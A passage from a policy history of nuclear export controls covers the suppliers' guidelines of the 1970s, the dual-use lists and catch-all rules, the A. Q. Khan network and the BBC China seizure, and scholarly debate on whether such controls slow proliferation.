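The rule on copies was meant to address indigenous production. A country that bought an enrichment plant might learn from it and build a second one at home without importing anything an exporter could control. Under the guidelines, a buyer had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that started up within an agreed period of at least twenty years. Suppliers would presume that any such plant used their technology, so the buyer couldn't avoid safeguards by claiming to have invented the design.

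The guidelines defined technology as "technical data in physical form", excluding anything already public. The definition covered drawings and manuals, but not what an engineer had learned by working in someone else's plant. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA that they did not yet have the laws to apply the rule fully, so even control over documents was incomplete at first.

### Why enrichment and reprocessing received special treatment

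A country with a safeguarded reactor still needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from its spent fuel, and an enrichment plant can switch from making reactor fuel to making weapons material. Inspection was a weak substitute for refusing to sell these plants, because by the time inspectors could report misuse, the buyer already had the equipment for the hardest stage of a weapons programme.

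The suppliers also had their own reasons for restraint. Kissinger's advisers thought France would not want other countries to gain nuclear weapons, which would reduce its standing, or to build enrichment plants that competed with its investments. American policy favoured plants owned jointly by several countries, which would give governments less reason to build their own.

The seven suppliers could agree on nothing stronger than "restraint." The United States had proposed requiring suppliers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, but the others objected, and the final text only encouraged it. George Vest, the State Department official who led much of the work, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but warned that they would not prevent a country from developing nuclear capabilities by itself.

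The suppliers failed to agree on whether a buyer must put all of its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, or only those connected with the sale. Canada pressed for the wider condition, later called full-scope safeguards, which would have covered the uninspected second reactor. According to Stewart, Britain counted four of the seven governments in favour in September 1975 and expected two more to follow if France agreed. French officials refused because the condition would have imposed the terms of a treaty that France had rejected. The group worked by consensus, so France's refusal was enough to block the condition.

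### The reprocessing and enrichment sales of the 1970s

Two large sales were already under discussion while the guidelines were being written. France had agreed to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, and West Germany was arranging to sell Brazil a range of nuclear technology, including an enrichment method. Kissinger had promised France that the new rules would not apply to existing contracts, so American officials had to raise both cases with the governments concerned.

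They had more success in Paris. France first tightened the safeguards in its contract with Pakistan, and by January 1977 British officials believed it was willing to cancel. According to Stewart, France gave Pakistan notice that March. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president in 1974, was more concerned about proliferation than his predecessors, and France also depended on the United States for some of its enriched uranium. Sarkar attributes much of the American success to bargains that gave France something in return. In October 1976 the French foreign minister told President Gerald Ford that he wanted French policy to look independent "even though it is coordinated with you".

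West Germany was harder to persuade. Sarkar argues that the United States had little to offer it, and that its private firms often had allies in the parts of the government that favoured exports. In December 1976 a senior West German official insisted that the agreement with Brazil could not be changed, but conceded that something had to be done about the concerns of Jimmy Carter, the incoming American president.

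Both governments also had commercial reasons to resist. French industry's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in the late 1960s to 18 per cent in the late 1970s, and West Germany's rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent. The United States was losing influence as a supplier over the same years. The US Atomic Energy Commission weakened that influence further in July 1974 by suspending new long-term contracts for enriched uranium, which gave allies another reason to develop their own enrichment and sell it.

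The lists played only a small part in the cancellation of the Pakistani contract because they did not cover it. The London meetings may have helped by making restraint respectable among suppliers, but the direct causes were French politics and American bargaining. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that after India's test, the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that gave up nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. He argues that this reduced demand for the weapons that export rules were meant to keep out of reach.

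The campaign against reprocessing also drew attention away from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Carter ended plans for civilian reprocessing in the United States and started an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which his officials hoped would build agreement on the subject. France worried that developing countries would see more meetings of the group as suppliers ganging up on them. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to continue, but after September 1977 the group did not meet again until 1991.

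### Pakistan buys the parts

By the time France withdrew, Pakistan was pursuing enrichment. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, had provided designs from Urenco, the enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Khan ran the programme in Pakistan from 1975 and used his contacts among Urenco's European suppliers to buy what it needed. He later sold centrifuge technology to other states.

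The trigger list was poorly suited to this kind of buying. For each type of plant, it set what later versions call a "functionally defined boundary" around the equipment that does the nuclear work. Suppliers had to apply the rules to sales of the whole set of major items inside that boundary, and to sales of any individually named item. For a centrifuge plant, the 1978 list named complete centrifuge assemblies, but not the many components and materials that go into a centrifuge or the ordinary industrial equipment that a plant also needs. A programme with its own designs and engineers could buy these separately and assemble them at home.

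Many of these goods were dual-use, or "grey area" items as British officials called them. One official warned that the government would punish exporters if it treated every order as suspect, but would let some of the goods go to weapons programmes if it accepted every plausible explanation. The suppliers had raised the problem in London between 1975 and 1977 but had not seriously discussed it.

Inverters, electrical devices that control the power supply to motors, became the test case. They are common in industry, including in lifts, but some types also suit centrifuges. The National Security Archive dates Britain's discovery of Pakistan's attempts to buy them to 1978 and 1979. Stewart, using British records released later, found that officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, and that the purchases led them to recognise a centrifuge programme.

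Britain took about two years to bring inverters under export control. In October 1978 a Department of Trade official reluctantly accepted the decision. He doubted that it would do much against proliferation and feared that it would harm other trade. He assumed that the government would refuse a licence only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be, so the control would depend on the buyer's likely purpose as well as on the item.

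A British ban would have achieved little if Pakistan could order from someone else. Officials therefore approached five countries whose firms they believed made inverters and six more whose firms they thought might. They did not approach a third group of countries that could have started production. They also avoided the Nuclear Suppliers Group, partly because it included the Soviet Union and they did not want to give Moscow an opening in Pakistan. France also preferred informal contacts. Some governments agreed to controls over the following years, but at different times and for different goods.

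Accounts of the American effort differ in emphasis. The National Security Archive describes the United States pressing other suppliers to block particular dual-use exports to countries such as Pakistan. Stewart describes an American diplomatic campaign that still concentrated on reprocessing while Pakistan was building centrifuges. The two efforts may well have overlapped, but if Stewart is right, the United States was putting much of its effort into blocking a route that Pakistan had already lost.

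### More detailed lists

In 1981 Britain took a proposal for controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, which had more members than the suppliers' group and was still meeting. The committee could also claim the authority of a treaty, which made it less vulnerable to the complaint that rich countries were running a cartel. Stewart sees signs that Britain also wanted to make Switzerland deal with the problem in a committee chaired by a Swiss.

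The committee added detail to its sections on gas centrifuges in February 1984, reprocessing in August 1985, and gaseous diffusion in February 1990. Its official history attributes the centrifuge revision to a decade of technical progress and does not mention Pakistan. Given the British proposal, Pakistan's purchases probably contributed to that revision.

For reprocessing plants, the 1978 guidelines named two kinds of equipment. The consolidated Zangger list, which the IAEA issued as *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), named six kinds of equipment or system and explained what each was for. A buyer who split an order for a plant into several smaller ones was now more likely to ask for something on the list, and a licensing officer was more likely to recognise it.

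But the committee existed to interpret Article III.2, so it could list only items especially designed or prepared for nuclear work. More detailed entries helped control specialised components, but they could not cover an ordinary inverter, even if it would be useful in a centrifuge plant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's mandate had no such limit, but the group wasn't meeting, and its list did not change until 1991. France still belonged only to that group, so it had not committed to the newer entries through either body.

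### How the lists score on the five tests

The lists of this period did well on three of the five tests for a chokepoint when applied to complete plants. There were few sellers, and the main ones took part in the London talks. Attempts to buy were visible because a sale on that scale took years of negotiation, and American intelligence was reporting on French contracts by October 1974. Officials could easily recognise a reprocessing plant as a nuclear item, although they could not be sure that a buyer's civilian explanation was true.

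The reprocessing plant does less well on the other two tests, necessity and difficulty of replacement. A country needs one only if it means to use plutonium. Pakistan had begun work on enrichment before France cancelled the plant, so by the substitution rule the cancellation set Pakistan back by no more than the difference between the two routes. The lists did cover both routes, but they would have hindered only a buyer who wanted finished equipment.

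The goods that Pakistan bought separately were much worse chokepoints. A centrifuge plant needs inverters, but Britain's inquiries suggested that about a dozen countries made or might make them. Ordinary industrial demand also made it hard to pick out the few orders that mattered.

In 1976, British officials learned from a handful of orders for industrial equipment that Pakistan was building centrifuges, which is more than they would have learned from the trigger list. Britain did not then control exports of inverters, and after September 1977 suppliers held no meetings at which it could ask for a common control.

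## Dual-use lists, catch-all rules and the Khan network, 1991–2004

In the 1980s Iraq equipped a secret weapons programme much as Pakistan had, by buying goods that no list covered. Other governments learned the extent of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991. That April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and assigned IAEA inspectors to find and dismantle it.

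### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraqi officials obstructed an inspection at an army barracks that other governments had identified from overhead images. After a visit by the agency's director general, they handed over a new declaration on 7 July 1991, admitting to work on enrichment by four methods (electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and a chemical process) but still describing the programme as peaceful. The inspectors later uncovered large parts of a weapons programme. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reports that the programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s and that it received significant help from Germans. The expectation may have been optimistic, given Dennis's doubts about the electromagnetic route.

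By November 1991 IAEA inspectors were also tracing Iraq's foreign purchases of equipment essential to its nuclear programme. The agency's eighth mission, with 12 inspectors and 7 support staff, spent a week in Iraq partly on this work.

Trigger lists had missed these purchases because Iraq could largely avoid ordering listed items. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, much of the secret effort went into acquiring unlisted dual-use goods and building trigger-list items from them. Even an order for a listed item would only have led to a demand for inspections, which Iraq had already accepted as a member of the NPT. Those inspections covered only what Iraq declared, which left out the secret work.

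### The dual-use guidelines of 1992

The suppliers had begun to act before inspectors went looking for Iraq's weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991. A summary of the British file on the meeting, *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023), records that members acknowledged the lack of agreed controls on dual-use exports and set up a working group to draft a list. An NPT review conference had recommended closer coordination the year before. The dual-use list was only partly a response to the exposure of Iraq's programme, although it is often described as one. The discoveries came in while the working group was negotiating and must have strengthened the case for the list.

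Twenty-seven governments adopted guidelines for dual-use exports and a list of "some 65 items" in Warsaw on 3 April 1992 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). They also agreed to make IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of significant new nuclear exports. France, which had blocked that condition in the 1970s, was among the 27.

Full-scope safeguards would not have stopped Iraq, which was already under them. In 1994 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a principle that covers such buyers. According to the group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a government should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The reason given is that treaty membership may not be a sufficient guarantee.

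### How an entry defines an ordinary good

The trigger list defines its items by their nuclear purpose. A lathe has no nuclear purpose until a buyer gives it one, so the dual-use list defines it by performance. Entry 1.B.2 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) covers machine tools that cut metals, ceramics or composites. A turning machine, or lathe, falls under the entry if it meets three conditions:

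- it can take electronic controls that guide two or more axes at once;
- it can work on pieces more than 35 millimetres across;
- its positioning accuracy is better than 6 micrometres along any straight axis.

Six micrometres is roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair.

The entry also specifies how to measure accuracy, since governments that measured it differently would control different machines. A builder can test five machines of one model and use the average instead of testing every machine. If a model falls just short of the threshold, the builder should reaffirm its accuracy every eighteen months, presumably because a small improvement would make it subject to controls. Machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or certain screws are exempt, however accurate they are.

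An exporter can therefore classify a lathe from its technical specifications without knowing anything about centrifuges. The group's members try to limit the list to goods that are "significant" and "controllable". The list covers equipment for producing fissile material and for making and testing the weapon itself.

### How a licensing officer judges the buyer

Listing a good does not ban its sale. Suppose a firm that says it makes parts for farm pumps orders a lathe that meets the entry. Under the guidelines, as they stand in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the exporter's government should first obtain a statement of the machine's intended use and location. It should also obtain an assurance that neither the machine nor any copy of it will be used in work on nuclear explosives or in a nuclear plant outside IAEA safeguards.

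The officer then checks whether the claims fit together. Pump parts may not need that accuracy, or the firm's trade may have no use for them. The officer also considers whether the buyer has diverted an earlier purchase, been refused before or bought through secret channels. The officer weighs country factors too, such as its treaty commitments, its safeguards and whether its export controls could stop someone from reselling the machine. If the country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure a right to consent to any resale.

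Members have agreed to refuse a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion", but not on how much risk is unacceptable, so two careful licensing officers could disagree about the same order. Each government decides on its own licences without a group vote.

### Refusal notices

A buyer whose application fails in one country can try another. By the substitution rule, the refusal then adds no more than the trouble of using the next supplier. The Warsaw arrangement addressed this by having members notify each other when they refuse a dual-use export. A member that later receives an application for such a transfer must consult the government that issued the notice before approving it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, calls this the "no undercut policy".

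Members only have to consult, so a member that hears the reasons for a refusal and disagrees can still sell. But a firm can no longer win an order just because its government doesn't know that another government has refused the same order. Every member also learns from a notice who is trying to buy what.

Notices help only if governments send them. In a 2002 report, the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, counted 951 notices across four export control groups, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It found that some members did not share complete and timely information on their licensing decisions, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation.

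According to the suppliers' history, few NPT members have had an application for a listed item refused, and nearly all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The group presents this as evidence that it restricts trade only in exceptional cases. But Iraq belonged to the treaty, as did Iran and Libya while they were secretly buying centrifuge technology. Refusals to members would also be rare if licensing officers relied too heavily on treaty membership.

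### Catch-all controls and the Additional Protocol

Any performance threshold leaves some useful goods uncontrolled. A catch-all control addresses this by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects it will be used for weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines at Göteborg in 2004. A catch-all control depends on purpose alone, whereas British officials in 1978 had expected to control inverters partly by the buyer's likely purpose.

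A catch-all rule also makes exporters do part of the detection. They usually know their customers better than officials do, but they want the sale, and a firm that asks few questions will find little reason to be suspicious.

The 2004 catch-all rule covers goods that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity but, unlike the rules for listed goods, does not mention uninspected nuclear plants. Officials who suspect that an unlisted pump is going to a secret enrichment plant may therefore have to connect the plant with a weapon before the rule clearly applies. The guidelines also only encourage governments to share catch-all refusals. This makes it easier for a buyer who is refused an unlisted item to get it from another supplier, who may not know of the refusal and won't find the item on a control list.

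Inspectors, meanwhile, received little regular information about trade. At Warsaw the suppliers had called for more reporting of nuclear exports to the IAEA. In 1997 the agency's board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol in force reports its exports of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, including the quantity and destination. An importing state must confirm a delivery if the agency asks. Inspectors can then compare the exporter's report with the importer's declarations and look into any mismatch.

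States report only equipment on a version of the trigger list, so their reports do not include ordinary lathes or inverters. States can also choose not to sign a protocol, and neither Iran nor Libya had one in force during its main dealings with Khan. Stewart concludes that the reforms after Iraq were real improvements but too narrow for the wider risks of nuclear trade, because governments had practical and political reasons to prefer ad hoc and voluntary measures.

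### What the Khan network sold

In the 1980s A. Q. Khan began using Pakistan's network of centrifuge suppliers to sell to other countries. According to openDemocracy, he made his first major deal in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Iran struggled to buy the parts and build the centrifuges itself, and in 1993 it returned to Khan for machines and parts. Their dealings continued on and off until about 1999. These supplies became the foundation of the centrifuge programme at Natanz.

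In February 2004, US President George W. Bush said the Khan network had provided Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs for Pakistan's older centrifuges and for more efficient ones, as well as components and, in some cases, complete machines (Arms Control Association, *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*). Analysts disagree about whether Khan's designs sped up his customers or slowed them down.

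In the mid-1990s Libya began negotiating for an entire enrichment plant, not just designs and samples. According to *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, the plant was to have 10,000 centrifuges, and Khan would have had to buy or machine about a million parts for it. The network also supplied uranium in the gaseous form that centrifuges use, and a nuclear weapon design.

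Libya resembled the least industrial countries in the 1964 Oak Ridge study, the ones that export controls had the best chance of stopping. No member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would openly have sold Libya the plant, but Khan sold it the whole package.

### Manufacture outside the controls

The network had many of the parts made to order. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that American and British investigators who inspected Libya's equipment traced it to about half a dozen key workshops. Khan's associates chose each workshop based on the component and the materials and machines needed to make it.

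The best known was SCOPE, a Malaysian precision-engineering company owned by an oil services group. Its ordinary products included parts for cars and for the petroleum industry. Malaysian police said in a report posted on Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, that SCOPE's components alone could not form a complete centrifuge. Other workshops were making the rest, so SCOPE's parts could still help build one.

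Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no comparable export controls, so SCOPE could export parts without the licence a German or Dutch firm would have needed. A foreign licensing officer reviewing a sale of machine tools to SCOPE would not have found it suspicious, because SCOPE was an established engineering company with an obvious use for them. SCOPE sent the parts to the network's hub in Dubai, which shipped them on in a separate transaction.

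Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, described components designed in one country, made in another, shipped through a third and assembled in a fourth for use in a fifth. Each government saw only part of this, and that part often looked like normal trade.

In January 2004 it was still unclear whether managers at the Malaysian factory had known that it was making centrifuge parts, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). If they did not know, a catch-all rule in Malaysia would have done little unless officials had warned them.

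Weak national laws explain only part of the network's success, because countries that had promised to control nuclear exports still had to detect them. South Africa was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the authorities there discovered a massive system for running 1,000 of Libya's centrifuges. Diplomats also told the newspaper that restricted technology had come from a European country.

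### The interception of the BBC China

The United States and its allies had many leads about Khan in the 1980s and 1990s but did not stop him. By 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* summarises a press account that the CIA had got inside the Malaysian factory and knew when five containers of centrifuge parts left in August 2003. Satellites followed them to Dubai, where the network relabelled the cargo "used machinery" and moved it to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The head of the company that owned the ship remembered the label as "building materials", but neither description would have led a customs officer to suspect an enrichment plant.

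On 4 October 2003 officials examined the ship in the Italian port of Taranto and confiscated the five containers. The seizure led to a raid in Johannesburg, and in December Libya renounced its weapons programme. Investigators then learned much more about the network from Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

The Los Angeles Times credits the interception with spurring Libya's decision. It probably helped, but Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, seven months before the ship reached Taranto, so it was already discussing giving up the programme.

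Export controls mostly failed in the Khan case. Khan sold centrifuge technology for about sixteen years, and it was exactly the kind of technology that governments had written the lists to control. According to RUSI, the containers taken from the BBC China were the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment. Intelligence agencies may have missed the first three, or they may have let them pass to learn more about the network.

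Still, Libya never got a working plant. Because it could not buy one openly or build one itself, it depended on a chain of workshops, middlemen and ships, and each link gave intelligence agencies another chance to discover the operation. The controls may deserve some credit for forcing Libya to rely on this chain. But the agencies found the shipment, not licensing officials, and without them the extra complexity would only have made the plant more expensive.

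### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the Security Council responded to the gap that Malaysia had exposed by adopting Resolution 1540, which requires every state to "take and enforce effective measures" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on exports and end users. Until then, governments outside the suppliers' arrangements had no general duty to run export controls.

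The resolution does not include a list of goods or define an effective control. A country can write its own list or copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, as the group encourages. A Security Council committee monitors how governments carry out the resolution but does not punish those that do little. In 2005, the suppliers added a commercial incentive by making effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for supplying nuclear material and equipment, and a factor in decisions about dual-use goods.

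### The two aluminium-tube cases

Governments can also learn of another country's weapons programme from its purchases, as Britain had from Pakistan's orders for inverters. The 1992 arrangement included regular exchanges of information about suspicious buying. But an order for a dual-use item may be innocent, and orders for high-strength aluminium tubes led to one accurate warning and another that was badly wrong.

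In April 2003 authorities stopped a shipment of such tubes that a German firm had sent towards North Korea without a licence. The tubes matched the outer casings of a centrifuge derived from Urenco's designs. American officials had accused North Korea of secret enrichment the previous October, and evidence of its dealings with Khan supported the accusation. Outside experts disagreed for years about how far the programme had got. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The tubes were good evidence that a programme existed, but not of its size or progress.

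In 2001 Iraq tried to import tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded they were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were poorly suited to that use and matched those in the artillery rockets Iraq already made. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies sided with the CIA, and the tubes became a prominent part of the public case for invading Iraq. ElBaradei told the Security Council in March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence the tubes were for anything but rockets. After the invasion, American investigators also concluded that rockets were the likely purpose. In October 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme, according to Dawn.

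Iraq's history made the wrong interpretation easier to believe. According to an IAEA text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, no key nuclear disarmament issues remained in December 1998, but uncertainty persisted about Iraq's progress on centrifuges. Inspectors left that month and did not return until November 2002. When the tubes appeared, nobody had checked Iraqi workshops for more than two years.

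A purchase is a stronger warning the more likely it is to come from a country with a weapons programme than from one without. In an invented example, an analyst sees a 20 per cent chance that a country has a secret enrichment programme. If such a programme would make an order for tubes ten times as likely, the order raises that chance to about 71 per cent. But if the country also makes rockets and would probably want the tubes anyway, the programme might make the order only 1.2 times as likely, and the chance rises to only 23 per cent. Because Iraq made rockets, analysts should have treated the tubes as weak evidence of an enrichment programme, whatever they already believed about its ambitions.

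Licensing officers usually ask whether a good suits its stated use, but that question also proved misleading. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets. Iraqi engineers later gave investigators a non-nuclear explanation for the mismatch, saying they had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate.

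### The cost of a badly set threshold

A threshold is too low if it covers goods that ordinary industry uses routinely. Firms then wait for licences they should not need, and officers have less time for the orders that matter and more innocent purchases that they might mistake for suspicious ones. In 2019 the suppliers clarified an entry on equipment for handling tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons, because a reader could take it to cover far more purification systems than they intended. They also stopped requiring a second licence for software that a buyer needs to install or repair equipment already exported under licence.

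If the threshold is too high, a weapons programme can buy adequate equipment below it. Governments also lose information, because no officer sees an end-use statement and no government issues a refusal notice. Only a catch-all control or an intelligence report can then draw attention to the sale. In the same 2019 revision, the group added tritium-production equipment to the list.

A threshold can also become too low as ordinary machines get more accurate. A three-year review that the suppliers finished in 2013 produced 54 amendments to their lists, and a group of technical experts now advises on outdated entries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) publishes changes every year and sends them to the IAEA in a combined text every three years. Each government can choose which publication to follow, so the same machine may for a time need a licence in one member country but not in another.

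Governments can set different thresholds for different buyers. A schedule to British sanctions regulations, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, extends controls to numerically controlled machine tools with an accuracy of 30 micrometres or better, five times coarser than the 6 micrometres in the suppliers' entry for lathes. That threshold would bring many more ordinary machines into licensing if it applied to all exports. Under sanctions it affects only trade with the target, so the government can accept a much higher share of false alarms.

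## Whether the nuclear controls worked

By 2004 governments had put controls on enrichment plants, on accurate lathes and, through catch-all rules, on almost anything an exporter had reason to suspect was meant for a weapons programme. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American officials expected in the early 1960s. Scholars disagree about how much credit the controls deserve. Since about 2005 they have studied the question through histories of individual programmes and statistics covering most countries.

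### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, has made the most direct case that the controls no longer work. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly all states can now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could deny them. If he is right, governments have been controlling exports at a chokepoint that disappeared some time ago.

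His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. For each one he looked at the kind of machine its engineers began with, whether foreigners helped them, and how long they took to produce a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, which puts the number of programmes at 21. Kemp gives the main results in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a collection on nuclear power and proliferation:

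- Seventeen of the twenty countries started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control.
- Fourteen developed such machines to a standard suitable for weapons without foreign assistance.
- Among programmes with known dates, development took 25 months on average, and roughly one to three years in most cases.

The teams were often small. The early American and British teams had at most 15 technical staff and almost no relevant experience, and they produced a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. In his review of Kemp's article, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts thirteen unaided countries instead of fourteen (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*), but the difference would not change the argument.

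Kemp also drew on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. One of these, the 1964 Oak Ridge evaluation, predicted that the least industrial countries would have to buy finished centrifuges, which seems to be a good reason to control exports. Kemp replies that the technology has not advanced since then but countries' ability to make it has, so a country that would have had to import centrifuges in 1964 may be able to make them now. He thinks the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

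He concluded that governments should worry less about supply and more about why states want nuclear weapons. They could reduce the threats that lead states to seek a deterrent, and build a norm of condemning leaders who pursue the bomb instead of admiring them. He did not propose abolishing the controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers them useful against higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to a weapon.

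However, all twenty countries in Kemp's study had "successfully acquired" centrifuges, so their average shows how long success takes but not how often attempts fail. Kemp criticises other analysts for drawing their lessons from the latest black-market cases, but his own choice of cases has a similar problem.

The countries that developed centrifuges independently were also mostly industrial economies, such as France, Sweden, Italy, Japan and Australia, although China, India and Brazil started programmes too. Kemp is therefore extrapolating from countries that usually had more resources when he claims that many or most developing countries could now do the same. His measure also covers only the work up to a centrifuge that is ready to manufacture. The country must then build and run a plant, which Kemp considers a larger but technically easier job, and design a weapon.

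By the substitution rule, Kemp's figures imply that a ban on centrifuge sales can at most delay a competent state by about two years and make it pay for a small team. A ban could achieve much more against a state that cannot organise a research programme, and Kemp accepts that some states can't.

### Six years against two

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, has argued since 2005 that tacit knowledge limits what a country can do with nuclear technology from abroad. His *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) divides the spread of a technology into four stages. New users get access to it, put it into production and fit it into the rest of their programme, while other governments try throughout to contain or reverse the result. A buyer can fail at any stage, so a sale does not show that the technology helped.

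He tests this on the Khan network, where he would expect the spread of technology to have helped most. Kemp and Montgomery largely agree about what happened. Khan took Pakistan a complex centrifuge design that Urenco had already abandoned. His plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistani engineers gave up plans for a simpler centrifuge to build Khan's, and had to change the rest of their enrichment plans. They made so many compromises that their machine performed worse than the centrifuges countries usually developed on their own. Libya and Iran later bought from Khan and had the same problems.

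Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani centrifuge took six years to complete, while simpler home-grown machines took an average of two. Kemp uses the comparison to argue that foreign help matters less than people think, so cutting it off would not stop a capable state. Montgomery takes it as evidence that a buyer can obtain technology and still benefit little from it.

The comparison is weak evidence for either conclusion. It compares one country with an average of others, many of which had stronger industries than Pakistan had in the 1970s. Pakistan might have needed more than two years even with a simple design. Programmes that don't use a stolen design can also be slow. Australia, the slowest of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, took almost six years to get from nothing to a working cascade, although that is a later milestone than the one in Kemp's average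 and the Australian team never had more than six people.

Britain and other suppliers also began to restrict Pakistan's purchases in the late 1970s. Export controls may therefore account for some of the six years, and the estimate does not separate their effect from that of the design's difficulty.

If the estimate is right and the design was to blame, the four extra years resulted from Pakistan's bad choice of design rather than from the controls. This is awkward for supporters of controls, because if the Dutch authorities had stopped Khan from copying the plans, Pakistan might have kept its simpler design and enriched uranium sooner.

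Kemp, however, identifies South Africa and Iraq as the two cases in which foreign help was sound and timely enough to speed up work on centrifuges. Experienced German engineers provided the help in both cases and could pass on tacit knowledge in person. Khan's customers received little of that knowledge because he mostly sold drawings and parts.

### The statistics on nuclear assistance

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, tried to measure the effect of foreign help across all countries. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) listed states that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" between 1945 and 2000. The term covered help with designing or building weapons, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, and help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce it. He left out research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges,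 and required at least two sources for every case.

Twelve states met the definition. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the same period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig estimated how such assistance changed the risk that a state would acquire the bomb in a given year, allowing for the state's wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and political system. The ranges in the table are calculated from his published standard errors.

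| Countries compared | Risk with assistance, relative to risk without | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| All 156 in the data | about 8 times (an increase of 711 per cent) | 2.3 to 28 times |
| The 18 with weapons programmes | about 4.4 times (an increase of 338 per cent) | 1.1 to 17 times |

The ranges are wide because nine acquisitions are very few for a statistical model with this many variables. Kroenig removed China, Israel and Pakistan in turn to check whether the result depended on any one country, and the finding held.

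Kroenig also recognised that suppliers do not choose recipients of nuclear technology at random, so he compared each recipient with the most similar country that had received nothing. The estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent. But this method can only match countries on measured traits, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants the bomb. His other research found that suppliers tend to help states that share an enemy with them, and those states may have been unusually determined to begin with. The estimate falls by about half when he looks only at states that already had weapons programmes, as one would expect if determination explains part of the effect.

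The coding has other problems. A state counts as a recipient from the first year of assistance, no matter how much it gets. Pakistan counts from 1974 because of the French reprocessing plant, although France later withdrew from that contract. Egypt counts because of French help in 1980, yet Kroenig also uses it as an example of a state that failed because suppliers kept turning it down.

The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages. In 1958 Israel had a small research reactor and little else. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully running. This kind of help includes skilled people, whom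 Khan's customers lacked.

Kroenig's results therefore support the restraint that suppliers showed in the 1970s over complete enrichment and reprocessing plants. They have much less bearing on lathes and inverters, which his definition leaves out. His model also gives Kemp some support, because in its estimates what a country can make for itself matters more than what it can import. States above a threshold of industrial capacity, which made their own steel and could generate a lot of electricity, had about thirty times the risk of other states.

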